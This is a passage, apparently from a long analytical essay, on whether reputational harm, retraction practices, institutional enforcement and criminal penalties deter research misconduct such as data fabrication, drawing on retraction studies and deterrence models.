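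The committee also wants to remove the stigma from retraction, so that honest authors will correct their mistakes. More retractions raise d, but a retraction that no longer suggests fraud does a fabricator less harm, so g falls unless a misconduct finding follows. If d rose from 2% to 4%, the loss needed to deter would drop from 49 times the gain to 24, and the change would be worth making as long as the loss from being caught stayed at least half as large as before.

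## How much does reputational harm cost, and who bears it?

The break-even rule also depends on g, the net loss to a cheat who is exposed. Some of that loss comes from official punishment, which requires a hearing. Colleagues can also impose an informal loss, without proving anything, by no longer citing the cheat's papers or by turning down a joint project. Edman274 puts this reputational harm first among the disincentives. Researchers have been able to measure some of it because journals publish their retractions.

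### Citations to earlier work

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examines how a retraction affects citations to an author's earlier papers. The study covers 667 retracted papers whose 1,737 authors had only one retraction, and about 45,000 earlier papers by those authors. The researchers matched each earlier paper with two others from the same field and year that had almost the same citation history up to the retraction. They used any citation gap that opened afterwards as their estimate of the penalty.

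When someone other than the authors reported the problem that led to a retraction, annual citations to each of the authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9%, or about 0.09 citations. The loss grew from 4.7% in the first two years to 12.5% after five. The average author had 26 earlier papers, so the total loss was 2.4 citations a year, compared with 2.9 for the retracted paper itself.

When authors reported the problem themselves, as they did in about a fifth of retractions, their earlier papers lost no measurable citations. Other scientists may be rewarding honesty, though Lu and colleagues accept that the errors people volunteer may simply be more innocent.

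This penalty is too small to deter much by itself. The chance of being caught, estimated from American misconduct findings, is 2.5%. At that rate, a researcher who cares only about citations and would lose an eighth of them if exposed would gain from faking if it raised citations by more than about 0.3%. The citation loss for fraud alone is probably larger, because the sample includes honest errors that other people found.

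Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, compared faculty members who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who had not. They found that after a retraction, citations to a scientist's earlier work fell by about 10% on average. Eminent scientists lost more than others when the cause was misconduct, but eminence made no detectable difference after an honest mistake.

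They think the drop happens because readers conclude that the author's work was mediocre all along. Suppose readers trust 90% of a star's papers and 60% of an ordinary scientist's, but would trust only 30% of the papers by anyone caught faking. After exposure, the star loses two-thirds of that trust and the ordinary scientist loses half. An honest mistake gives readers little reason to doubt the other papers, so neither scientist loses much.

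Researchers with the strongest reputations have the most to lose from being caught cheating, as Edman274's argument requires. But in Lacetera and Zirulia's model, readers are least likely to check stars' papers, so the researchers who face the heaviest penalty are also the least likely to receive it.

Maimone, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations*, found no significant citation loss in the three years after scholars were publicly accused of scientific misconduct. Scholars accused of sexual misconduct did lose citations, although the accusation had nothing to do with their research. Yet when the team surveyed 240 academics, they said they would rather cite someone accused of sexual misconduct than a data fabricator.

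The result is only weak evidence against reputation as a deterrent, because just 15 people in the sample had been accused of scientific misconduct. They lost an estimated 0.74 citations per paper per year relative to matched colleagues, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 2.1 to a gain of about 0.6. The data are therefore consistent with a loss as large as the one for sexual misconduct, about 2. Three years is also early to measure the effect, since the losses that Lu and colleagues measured were largest after five.

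### Leaving science

After the accusation, the 15 accused scholars published about eight and a half fewer papers a year than their matched colleagues. This drop was far larger than any drop in their citations, which matter less to a researcher whose career has ended.

Mongeon and Larivière (2014), in *Costly Collaborations*, followed researchers whose biomedical papers were retracted between 1996 and 2006. Retraction notices or investigations had named 79 of them as responsible for fraud. Of these, 45 published nothing in the next five years, and the output of the other 34 fell by a median of 65%.

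These figures allow a rough estimate of g. If 57% of researchers exposed for cheating stop publishing and the rest publish about 65% less, exposure eliminates around 85% of a researcher's future papers on average. At a 2.5% chance of being caught, that penalty deters only fakes worth less than about 2% of a career's remaining output. A fabricated result that wins somebody a first job is worth far more.

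Even this estimate is too high for reputation alone, because many of the 79 will also have faced official penalties. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* describes a similar fall in output for most of 44 American faculty members after the government named them. The estimate of 79 people's losses also leaves out income from other work, and it can't separate people nobody would hire from people who chose to leave.

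A larger and newer study, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli's *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (2023), covers every author on a retracted paper. It linked the Retraction Watch database to publication records and found that authors often left scientific publishing after a retraction, especially those with less experience. The 2025 version in *Nature Human Behaviour* covers 4,578 papers and just under 15,000 authors, according to Briefly's *Retractions can reshape scientists' careers in unexpected ways*. About 45.9% of the authors stopped publishing around the time of the retraction. They were more likely to stop if the retraction was for misconduct or plagiarism, or if it attracted attention online.

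That percentage includes people who would have stopped publishing anyway, so it doesn't measure the effect of retraction alone. Many people on a biomedical paper are students or technicians who were never going to publish much. In Mongeon and Larivière's comparison group, whose papers came from the same journal issues and were not retracted, 12.1% published nothing in the following five years.

### Whether anyone notices

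A bad reputation harms a fabricator only if the people who matter hear about it. Many scientists evidently don't hear about retractions or don't check for them. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a matched set. Retraction cut average citations from about five a year to two, so scientists were still citing the retracted papers.

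One of the most publicised retractions of the pandemic shows the same thing. *The New England Journal of Medicine* withdrew a COVID-19 study because of misconduct by the company that supplied its data. *Research Misconduct and Medical Journals* reports that of 652 verified citations of the study, 355 came more than three months after the retraction, and only 115 mentioned it. Researchers who don't notice that a paper they cite was retracted are unlikely to know which of its authors to avoid.

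Collaborators seem to stay after a retraction, though they ought to be better informed. Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, studied 24,209 authors with at least one retraction and found that they averaged 24.9 collaborators, against 19.8 for co-authors who had never had one. They conclude that stigma rarely affects collaboration. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because people who publish a lot have both more collaborators and more papers that could be retracted. It also counts innocent co-authors of a bad paper among the "retracted" authors.

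Researchers who keep publishing after a retraction apparently do not become outcasts. Mongeon and Larivière found that innocent co-authors who continued to publish worked in teams of about the same size before and after the retraction. Memon and colleagues found that authors who stayed in research tended to keep their less senior and less productive co-authors, but that their new co-authors were more influential.

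Scientists can also remain eminent after a retraction. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025) reports that, among the world's most-cited scientists by career-long impact, 2.8% of those in the United States, 8.2% in China and 9.2% in India had at least one retracted paper. Many of those retractions will have been for honest errors. Scientists with many retractions seem to fare worse. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (2026) finds that several such scientists ranked among the most cited over their whole careers, but only a minority still did in the most recent year, though some of the others may have retired.

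### Innocent co-authors

Reputational harm also reaches people who did nothing wrong. Mongeon and Larivière found that 27.6% of co-authors of fraudulent papers who were not responsible for the fraud published nothing in the next five years, compared with 20.3% of co-authors of papers retracted for error and 12.1% of the comparison group.

Among innocent authors, first authors suffered most. In biomedicine, they have usually done most of the work and are often junior. About 39% of innocent first authors on fraudulent papers stopped publishing, compared with 11% of first authors in the comparison group. For last authors, usually the senior people who supervised the work, the figures were 21% and 5%. There were only 45 innocent first authors, and some may have left in disgust rather than because others shunned them. Still, their rate of leaving was closer to the 57% among guilty authors than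 to the 11% among ordinary first authors.

Blame also depends on who else is on the paper. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2019) found in *The Reverse Matthew Effect* that a retraction had little effect on citations to eminent co-authors' earlier work but substantially reduced citations to the earlier work of less eminent ones, especially when they had worked with somebody eminent. The title reverses the sociologist Robert Merton's "Matthew effect", in which famous scientists get most of the credit for joint work.

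Junior coauthors can get most of the blame for fraud even when readers reason sensibly. Suppose readers think a star has a 1% chance of having faked the data and a junior colleague a 4% chance. If they then learn that exactly one of the two did it, the probability that it was the junior colleague is about 80%. If both coauthors were junior, it would be 50% for each. The junior researcher therefore faces more suspicion for having worked with a star, even if the star is the cheat, as Stapel was.

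The finding seems to contradict Azoulay and colleagues, who found that eminent scientists lose more after misconduct. Both can be true if eminent scientists are safe while readers are guessing who is to blame, but lose heavily once readers know. That would give an eminent scientist who plans to fake data a reason to have junior co-authors.

### Making the whole team answer for fraud

Reputational harm to co-authors might be useful, because they can see better than any reader whether a study took place. In *Optimal Culpability in Research Teams*, a University of Southampton discussion paper, Dömötör, Maniadis and Tsakas (2024) model what happens when institutions deliberately hold colleagues responsible.

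In the model, a junior scientist can fake data and a senior one can't. The senior scientist doesn't see whether the junior one has cheated. She can abandon the project, go ahead without checking, or pay to check. A more accurate check costs more, and if it suggests fraud, she abandons the project. Outside authorities catch some published fakes but never accuse an honest team. The model assumes that the junior scientist, like the graduate students in the break-even calculations, has too little to lose for any permitted punishment to stop him.

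If only the cheat is held responsible, the senior scientist gains on average even from a project that may be fake, so she never checks and he always cheats. In the model, punishing her only if she knew about the fraud changes nothing, even though it sounds like the fairest rule, because she can avoid knowing by not checking.

If the senior scientist is responsible whether or not she knew, and the penalty is large enough that a fake project is worse for her than no project, she has a reason to check the work. Let a be her expected loss from a published fake, b her gain from honest work, and k a measure of the junior scientist's temptation. When a and b are equal, he fakes with probability (1 − a)/2, and she checks just often enough to leave him indifferent between faking and honest work. The table uses the model's formulas with b = 0.4 and k = 0.1. At that value of k, cheating brings him 50%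 more than honesty, even after allowing for punishment.

| Who answers for fraud | Projects he fakes | Honest papers per 100 projects | Fake papers per 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheat alone | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Both, and she loses 0.2 | 52% | 43 | 31 |
| Both, and she loses 0.4 | 30% | 67 | 19 |
| Both, she loses 0.4, and his penalty is heavier | 30% | 68 | 24 |

Doubling her loss cuts published fraud and increases honest research. In the last row, a heavier penalty for him lowers his extra gain from cheating from 50% to about 22%, but more fakes get published because he cheats as often as before and she checks only about 22% of projects instead of 40%. This is Tsebelis's result with a colleague in place of the police. In some cases of the model, the best policy is to punish only the senior scientist.

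Some fraud always remains unless trust breaks down so far that one researcher refuses to work with the other and no research gets done. This breakdown is possible at every level of punishment, so a harsh rule might also discourage collaboration.

One objection to the rule is that it punishes innocent people, which Dömötör and colleagues present as a trade-off between ethics and results. Their planner counts honest and fake papers but not the harm to a supervisor who checked carefully and was fooled. A planner who counted that harm would choose a lighter penalty, though not necessarily none.

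A practical objection, which may be more serious, is that the senior scientist in the model makes no choices after the paper is published. Real co-authors sometimes discover fraud later, and a rule that ruins them along with the cheat gives them a strong reason to say nothing. Insiders exposed Stapel, so silencing insiders could prevent more detection than extra checking would add. Exempting co-authors who come forward would help, though the exemption would also need to protect them from the informal blame.

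Reputation already works a little like the Southampton rule, since colleagues avoid a cheater's co-authors without asking who knew what. But it puts the most pressure on the wrong people. Under the model, pressure should fall on whoever is able to check, and the junior first authors who suffer most are often dependent on the person they would have to check. Stapel's doctoral students, for example, could hardly demand to visit the schools where he said he collected data.

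### Retraction without blame

Much of this harm arises because readers can't tell a retraction for fraud from one for a mistake. Simonsohn's proposal that journals retract papers without asking whether the data are fake would make that harder, at least at first. Journals now set a high bar for retracting papers and a higher one for accusing researchers of fraud, and he thinks only the bar for accusations makes sense. Editors don't investigate why a study was bad when they reject a manuscript, and he sees no reason for them to do so after publication. He thinks retraction should be fairly routine because so many things can go wrong in a study.

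His examples are all things an outsider can establish without a confession. A paper's averages might be implausibly similar across groups, or its posted data might use a scale from 1 to 11 when the original questionnaire used 1 to 7.

More retractions can raise the expected penalty for fraud even if each one carries less stigma. Suppose journals now retract 100 papers a year, half of them fraudulent, and readers think each retracted author is 50% likely to have cheated. If a new rule led journals to retract 100 fraudulent papers and 250 mistaken ones, that suspicion would fall to about 29%. Twice as many fabricators would be exposed, and if reputational loss is proportional to suspicion, each would lose about 57% as much as before. The expected penalty for faking would therefore rise by about 14%.

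The same change is hard on honest authors as a group. Before, 50 of them were each under 50% suspicion, and now 250 are each under 29%, so the total undeserved suspicion almost triples. *A Call to Reform Unfair Retraction Practices That Disproportionately Penalize Early-Career Researchers* (2025) argues that retraction already stigmatises people even when the mistake was innocent. Mongeon and Larivière's figures support this, since co-authors of papers retracted for error were also more likely to stop publishing than the comparison group.

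Journals still have to correct papers, but their notices could say what was wrong and who reported it, which would let honest authors separate themselves from cheats by reporting their own errors. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that readers already make this distinction. Self-reporting would lose some of its value as a sign of honesty once cheats learned to use it, because a fabricator who hears that critics have asked for the data could quickly report an "error" and keep a good reputation. Simonsohn's rule therefore still works against fabricators only if an employer or funder investigates self-reported errors.

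### A price on getting it wrong

Gelman goes further than Simonsohn and wants researchers to face consequences for their mistakes. In *Reputational incentives and post-publication review* (2017), he discusses errors that happen to suit their authors' views, made by people he mostly believes to be sincere. Publishing a striking claim brings attention and a better career, so he argues that getting it wrong should bring some penalty, though not necessarily an equal one. He wants critics to keep reminding people of errors that authors refuse to correct. He includes himself, since he has published a false theorem and once had to retract the whole empirical section of a paper because his team had coded a key variable backwards.

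The earlier example of a researcher who divides effort between producing papers and checking them shows why this could work. Halving the pay for papers restored the checking but cut output by two-thirds. If a reputation for accuracy instead raised the value of each unit of checking from 1 to 1.5, checking would rise to the same level and output would fall by only a sixth. But this depends on critics finding the errors. If they find one in ten, the reputational loss for each one found has to be ten times as large.

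One of Gelman's commenters feared that the people he names gain whenever their names are repeated, favourably or not. Gelman had praised economists for criticising each other harshly. Dale Lehman, an economist, replied that they do so to advance their own careers, and that knowing about incentives makes their behaviour more purposeful rather than better. Another commenter, Eric, thought that nearly every empirical paper misses something important, so what matters is whether authors admit it. Gelman agreed that everyone makes mistakes but said the people he criticised had failed to learn from theirs.

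Eric's version is better for deterrence because it penalizes authors for refusing to correct their errors, which gives them a reason to come forward. Penalizing every error would give them a reason to hide their mistakes.

### Does blaming the system weaken shame?

Edman274's claim that talk of bad incentives spares cheats from disgrace is about g. Retraction studies can't test it, because they measure what colleagues did afterwards but not what they believed about incentives.

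Arguing that academics are trapped by their careers might reduce the punishment they receive for cheating, but the closest evidence is indirect and comes from psychology. In 2014, Azim Shariff and colleagues reported that people who had read a passage arguing against free will recommended a prison term for a fictional killer about half as long as others did. A later meta-analysis by Oliver Genschow and colleagues found that such passages lower belief in free will, but found no good evidence that they change anything else. Recommending a prison term is also very different from deciding whether a department should hire someone.

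Even if excuses weaken colleagues' disapproval, this would matter little for fabrication. Most of a fraudster's loss comes from the end of their career, and a university will rarely want to employ them even if it believes publication pressure contributed to the fraud. P-hacking seldom leads to a hearing or a retraction, so colleagues' disapproval is almost the whole penalty, and little of the penalty is left if excuses weaken it. This gives some support to Yarkoni, whose post was mainly about such practices.

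Excuses may also do harm earlier, by reducing the guilt that would deter a tempted person from cheating. Guilt is certain, while punishment depends on exposure. If the chance of exposure is 2.5%, it takes 40 units of punishment to replace each unit of guilt that an excuse removes.

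## Does formal enforcement deter research misconduct?

Employers and governments usually have to investigate before they dismiss a researcher or cut off grants, but these formal penalties can be much heavier than lost citations.

### The American system

American universities investigate their own researchers, and the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reviews the results when the health department paid for the work. Under the current federal regulation (eCFR, *Responsibilities of Institutions*), a university first checks that an allegation is credible and specific. It then has 90 days for an inquiry into whether the case deserves a full investigation and 180 days for the investigation itself, though ORI can grant more time. After its review, ORI may add its own finding.

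The health department can then reprimand the researcher, require supervision of federally funded work, end a grant or try to recover the money, according to eCFR's *Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. Barring someone from all federal funding requires a separate procedure. The regulation calls the purpose of these penalties "remedial" and does not mention deterrence. It treats blaming others as an aggravating factor, so a researcher who blames bad incentives may get a heavier penalty.

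The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) seldom uses these powers. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that it closed 127 cases that universities had fully investigated. In 43 of them, it agreed that there had been no misconduct. In 82, the university had found misconduct, but ORI decided that a separate finding was unwarranted or that the university had done enough. ORI made only two misconduct findings, the fewest since at least 2006, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025), which also describes staff cuts at the health department that year. Martin and Merrill (2026) report that ORI made six findings in 2024 and declined to pursue 43 cases.

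The earlier estimate of 2.5% for d, the chance of being caught, compared ORI's usual ten findings a year with about 400 new fabricators. Counting university verdicts as well gives 49 cases in 2024 and 84 in 2025, which raises d to between 12% and 21%. The loss needed to deter faking then falls from 39 times the gain to between four and seven times. This is a rough range, because some of the cases were plagiarism and the 400 is an estimate. With the Dutch survey's much higher figures, the chance of being caught within three years would be about 1% or less.

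Researchers caught by a university may face much milder consequences than those named by the government. ORI wanted the revised rule, which has applied in full since January 2026, to let it publish notices of university investigations even when it made no finding itself. HHS dropped the proposal after commenters objected that it would breach confidentiality and exceed ORI's authority. ORI therefore publishes nothing about most of the people whom universities find guilty.

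A public finding of misconduct can come too late to matter. Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI's first finding of 2026* (2026) describes a cancer researcher in Oklahoma who falsified data in grant applications from 2019 and 2020. The government imposed three years of supervision on any federally funded research he did and barred him from advising its health agencies, but he had been working for a private company since 2021.

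### When universities judge their own staff

A university that finds a successful researcher guilty may lose grants, have to repay money and attract bad publicity. In *The case for criminalizing scientific misconduct*, Said (2024) quotes Richard Smith, a former editor of the *British Medical Journal*, as saying that universities have a "tremendous conflict of interest". Said's main example is a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease whose lead author, Sylvain Lesné, worked at the University of Minnesota. After *Science* reported signs of image manipulation, all the authors except Lesné agreed to retract the paper. The university closed its review of those images without finding misconduct.

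The break-even rule applies to the university too. Suppose a professor will bring in $3 million before retiring, and a cover-up would cost the university $12 million if it came out. The university then gains on average by clearing a guilty professor if the chance of exposure is below 20%. A higher chance of exposure may be why universities sometimes act against famous researchers. Harvard knew that the critics who accused Francesca Gino ran a widely read blog, so it could hardly expect the matter to stay private.

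American universities must keep anyone with personal, professional or financial ties to the accused, the accuser or the witnesses off the case. This rule keeps the professor's friends off the committee, but it doesn't address the university's own interest in the grants. The main safeguard against a whitewash is ORI, which can revoke the assurance that an institution needs to receive federal health research money. Losing that money would be an enormous penalty, but ORI manages more than 6,000 assurances and handled 18 compliance reviews in 2025, so few universities can expect even a review.

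Danish universities no longer rule on research misconduct. *Country Report Denmark*, from ENRIO, a network of European integrity offices, says that a national board has handled all misconduct cases since July 2017, while universities deal with questionable research practices. The board can inform employers, publishers, funders and sometimes the police.

Sweden set up a national board in 2020 to rule on research misconduct, but employers still choose the penalty and have six months to report what they did, according to ENRIO's *Country Report Sweden*. A university that wants to protect a researcher can therefore still be lenient, though it can no longer declare them innocent.

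Independent boards can be slow. In April 2024 the Swedish board found that a professor at Halmstad University had intentionally plagiarised a student's report. The professor appealed to three bodies in turn. Once the verdict was final, the university announced in October 2025 that another board would decide whether the plagiarism justified dismissal (*Misconduct in research is handed over to the Government Disciplinary Board*, 2025).

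### China's heavier penalties

Chinese hospitals and universities also punish their own staff, but they do so under national rules adopted in 2022, and the government publishes the names of those punished. On 5 November 2026 the National Health Commission, which oversees hospitals, described 12 cases involving paper mills that hospitals had punished under the rules of China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Most of the lead authors can't run publicly funded research for ten years. Several can't apply for promotion for up to ten years, and one lost a job title obtained through the misconduct. Hospitals also reclaimed bonuses and publication fees. One paper dated from 2017. Two manuscripts had never been published, but hospitals barred their authors from publicly funded research for five years because they had bought data.

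ScienceNet.cn's *国家卫生健康委通报28起科研失信行为* (2026), a notice from July, lists two doctors at one hospital in Jiangxi who are permanently barred from publicly funded research. Both had several papers in the notice, and an author with several cases received only the heaviest of the penalties. The hospital cleared many of the doctors' co-authors.

This sentencing method weakens deterrence for people who have already cheated. A later notice that month, under the same Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology rules, merged one doctor's unpublished manuscript with nine earlier cases. The lifetime ban stayed the same, with a five-year bar on promotion. For someone who has already bought one paper, buying a second raises the chance of exposure but perhaps adds little punishment.

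The cost of these penalties depends on why somebody bought the paper. A hospital doctor may want it only for promotion, in which case a ban on research funding takes away very little. Suppose a doctor with 20 years left to work could earn a promotion honestly in five years, but a fake paper brings it immediately. If the hospital later revokes the title and blocks promotion for five years, the doctor still spends 15 years in the higher post, the same as an honest colleague. With a five-year bar, even certain detection would only cancel the gain. A ten-year bar would leave the doctor five years worse off, and faking would stop paying once the chance of being caught passed 50%. (This assumes that promotion resumes as soon as the bar ends, and it ignores disgrace and repaid bonuses.)

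How China finds these cases could therefore matter more than the length of the bans. The commission was following up leads from other government departments. The unpublished manuscripts, which no reader could have seen, suggest that some of those leads came from the mills' own records. A mill's customer list identifies every buyer on it, even those whose fake data are convincing.

### After the sanction

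Many sanctioned researchers continue to work in science. In *Life After Research Misconduct* (2017), Galbraith searched public records for 284 people whom ORI had sanctioned and found signs of later research, such as publications or federal grants, for 134 of them (47%). According to Medical Brief, 23 received funding from the National Institutes of Health after their sanctions, and 17 of those, or 6% of the 284, won more than $101 million for 61 new projects.

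Most did much worse than those 17. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* found that federal health funding for researchers named by ORI between 1997 and 2007 fell from $23.2 million in the five years before the finding to $6.8 million in the five years after. The median fall in publications per year was 92% among 35 researchers whose full careers the study could follow. The two studies are compatible because Galbraith counted any sign of research activity, even a single paper.

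Some of the decline began before ORI announced anything, so the formal sanction did not cause all of it. University investigations may already have damaged these people's work, or people short of money may have been more likely to cheat.

Publicity can outlast the sanction. McCook's *Life After Fraud* describes someone whose penalty lasted three years but still comes up first in an online search 20 years later, and who can't get a job. Three years of supervision is mild by comparison. ORI's decision not to publish university verdicts may therefore have reduced deterrence by more than any of its formal penalties could restore.

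Helping offenders return to research would have the opposite effect, because it would lower g, the loss from being caught, for anyone thinking of cheating. *BEYOND Guidelines for Preventing and Addressing Research Misconduct* (De la Cruz Bernabe, Aryal, Coman and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering rehabilitation, with mentoring and chances to rebuild trust, where the circumstances justify it. This might still be worth doing if it persuaded more people to confess, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

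### Is it better to catch more people or punish them harder?

Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters crime more than the size of the punishment does. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, concluded that visible policing can prevent crime, while making long prison sentences longer does little to deter it. Nagin stressed the risk of being caught rather than the risk of conviction. A 2017 review by Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary also found much less evidence that harsher punishment deters crime than that policing does.

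Laboratory results are more mixed, according to the literature survey in Jing and Riyanto (2022), *Certainty and Severity of Punishment in Crime and Corruption Deterrence*. When Nagin and Greg Pogarsky gave people a chance to cheat, more certain detection reduced cheating and a more severe penalty did not. Lana Friesen's experiment with a simulated crime found the reverse. In another experiment, Michael Block and Vernon Gerety found that students responded more to severity and prisoners more to certainty.

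Scientists may resemble the students more than the prisoners. They usually have a career to lose, and inventing a dataset takes planning, which gives them time to consider the consequences. The evidence against harsher penalties also comes largely from lengthening sentences that are already long, so we can infer little from it about the effect of replacing three years of supervision with prison.

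The evidence for certainty doesn't transfer neatly to research either, because it comes largely from visible policing, and no one polices scientists as they enter data. A journal that announces random checks of raw data may come closest, but the checks would deter only researchers who believed they could be exposed.

Jing and Riyanto's own experiment is more informative about universities than about researchers who fabricate data. One player could commit a crime for profit, and a second player, the monitor, saw it and reported to a third. The criminal could bribe the monitor to report that nothing had happened. The third player had some chance of discovering a false report, in which case the monitor lost a wage. A university that investigates a star professor is in a similar position to the monitor, with the professor's grants in place of the bribe.

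The researchers compared two arrangements with the same expected cost of taking a bribe. When discovery was likely and the wage at risk was low, making discovery still more likely reduced both crime and bribery, while raising the wage reduced only bribery. When discovery was unlikely and the wage was high, neither change had a significant deterrent effect, and raising the wage may even have increased bribery.

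ORI's oversight of universities resembles the second arrangement, with a very large penalty that almost nobody expects to receive. If the result carries over, threatening universities with an even larger loss of funds would achieve little, and auditing more of their investigations would be the better first step. But the participants played for small sums in a laboratory, and a university with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake may be more cautious.

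### Prosecution and Said's proposed law

Prosecution is rare. ORI must refer suspected criminal or civil fraud to the Justice Department or another investigator, but only a handful of American researchers appear to have gone to prison for faking data, perhaps one or two for every hundred people ORI has sanctioned.

Eric Poehlman, an obesity researcher, admitted fabricating data in 17 federal grant applications and was the first person to accept a lifetime ban from seeking federal funding, according to McCook, in *Research's Scarlet List*. He also served a year and a day in prison. Dong-Pyou Han of Iowa State University received a prison sentence of nearly five years in 2015 for adding human antibodies to rabbit blood to make an HIV vaccine look effective. Stapel, who fabricated far more papers than most, agreed to 120 hours of community service in the Netherlands.

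Said thinks Congress should pass a law against scientific misconduct. Prosecutors now have to rely on general laws against mail fraud, wire fraud and false statements to the government, and they mostly bring cases over grant applications. Following Susan Kuzma, a Justice Department lawyer, he wants a law that also covers published papers, defines misconduct clearly and lets courts consider harm to everyone who relied on the fake research. It would also stop fraudsters from escaping prosecution by saying they kept no records. He would combine the law with an independent committee like Denmark's.

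His strongest point is his estimate that if the 2006 Alzheimer's paper delayed a successful treatment by one year, 36 million years of healthy life were lost. He makes clear that the delay is an assumption, and other papers supported the same theory. But even a tiny fraction of that harm would justify a heavier punishment than many ordinary frauds receive.

That argument is about what fabricators deserve, but deterrence depends on how often courts convict them. Suppose faking brings a gain of 10 if it goes undetected, the chance of exposure is 12%, and exposure already brings a loss of 20. The expected gain from faking is then 6.4. If courts imprison one in ten of those exposed, prison has to be a further loss of 533, about 53 times the gain from undetected faking, to reduce the expected gain to zero. If they imprison half, the loss has to be about 107. For a graduate student with little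 to lose in academia, a year in prison might well be that bad. A law that prosecutors hardly ever used would have much less effect.

Proving intent would be one obstacle. ORI needs only to show that misconduct is more likely than not, while a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant meant to deceive. The dispute over Gino's data file shows how much work that could take. Defendants could also refuse to help, because they have a right to silence. ORI, by contrast, can treat cooperation as a reason for leniency, and investigators can sometimes hold missing evidence against the accused. Requiring researchers to keep records would avoid part of the problem, because prosecutors could then charge those who didn't.

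Criminal penalties may also lead people to report less misconduct. Zollman's worry that scientists will protect friends from harsh penalties is stronger when the penalty is prison. A doctoral student who might accept that a supervisor should lose a grant may not want to send the supervisor to jail. Said doesn't discuss this objection. If the new law reduced d from 12% to 8% by silencing insiders, the total loss from exposure needed to deter cheating would rise from about seven times the gain to nearly twelve times. The law would have to add that increase before it deterred anyone new.

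He does answer three other objections. Some people doubt that prison deters scientists, but he sees no reason why scientists would behave differently from other fraudsters. Others fear that courts will start punishing selective reporting, and he points out that Danish law covers fabrication and falsification and leaves questionable practices to universities. He thinks the risk of convicting innocent people is a reason for proper procedures, as it is with any crime.

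### Innocent people

The case of the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, which Said mentions as a warning, shows how proper procedures can protect an accused researcher. ORI found her guilty of misconduct in 1994, and an appeals board cleared her in 1996, ten years after a colleague first questioned her work. The board held a full hearing with witnesses. Under the revised American rule, an administrative law judge instead reviews the written record to decide whether ORI's findings were reasonable. This is quicker but gives the accused less chance to test the evidence.

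Wrongful findings can also weaken deterrence, because honesty is less attractive if investigators may punish honest people too. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) starts from a formula for the penalty needed to deter someone who keeps the gain from an offense even when caught. The penalty has to exceed the gain divided by (1 − e − m), where e is the chance of punishing an innocent person and m is the chance of missing a guilty one.

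If investigators miss 90% of cheats and never punish honest people, the penalty has to be ten times the gain from cheating to deter it. If they also punish 5% of honest people, it has to be 20 times the gain. At 10%, no penalty works, because honest people are punished as often as cheats.

Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory by letting participants steal from one another while varying the probabilities of punishing the innocent and of letting thieves go unpunished. Both errors led to more theft, and punishing the innocent had the larger effect. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to ordinary risk aversion, because the same fine hurts an honest person more than a thief, who has the stolen money to soften the loss. Participants showed no additional dislike of wrongful punishment.

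This effect is probably negligible for research currently. Even 50 wrongful findings a year among the roughly 300,000 researchers the National Institutes of Health supports would put e below 0.02%. The effect might become important if institutions started punishing people based on automated flags, which can be wrong much more often.

A more immediate problem is that accusations can harm innocent researchers. In 2025, 43 of the 127 cases that ORI closed after a full investigation, about one in three, ended with no misconduct finding. The revised rule lets universities disclose an allegation before they reach a finding. In Defino's *ORI Makes First Misconduct Finding Since October; Concerns Agency Is ‘Slowing Down’*, the lawyer Paul Thaler warns that "the whole world" will then see that a researcher is under investigation. Disclosure warns readers earlier and makes an accusation more damaging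 for the guilty, but on these figures it would hurt about one innocent person for every two guilty ones. Universities must make reasonable efforts to restore the reputations of people they clear, if asked, but this may not be possible once the news has spread.

### When a fine becomes a price

Small penalties can increase the behaviour they are meant to discourage. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres rose over the following weeks and settled at almost twice its earlier rate, while the other four centres saw no such increase. When the six centres dropped the fine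 after about three months, parents continued to arrive late just as often.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine changed how parents understood the situation. Before the fine, parents saw a teacher's waiting as a favour and may have felt guilty about asking for it too often. Afterwards, it looked like a cheap service they could buy. Alternatively, parents may have feared a worse penalty, such as the centre refusing to keep their child, and learned from the fine that they wouldn't face one.

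In the break-even rule, a cheat suffers guilt c whether or not anyone finds out. A penalty can backfire if it reduces c by more than it adds to the expected punishment. Suppose a researcher's guilt is equivalent to a loss of 5, and a new fine of 20 has a 5% chance of being imposed. The fine adds only 1 to the expected punishment. If it also makes cheating feel like a business risk and reduces guilt from 5 to 3, the researcher is more likely to cheat than before.

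A penalty is most likely to look like a price when it is small and carries no blame, especially if paying it settles the matter. Only reclaiming a bonus would come close, since the cheat would have had an interest-free loan. A public finding of fabrication is very different, because the disgrace continues after the formal penalty ends. Fines for questionable practices are more likely to look like a price, since many researchers already regard those practices as normal, and so are the fines some countries impose for unreported clinical trials. However, Gneezy and Rustichini studied parents, and no comparable experiment seems to exist for researchers.

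### Has misconduct fallen anywhere?

No country appears to have shown that misconduct fell after it tightened enforcement. Fanelli and colleagues found lower retraction rates in countries with national misconduct procedures, but they compared countries at a single point in time, so their results can't show whether enforcement reduced misconduct.

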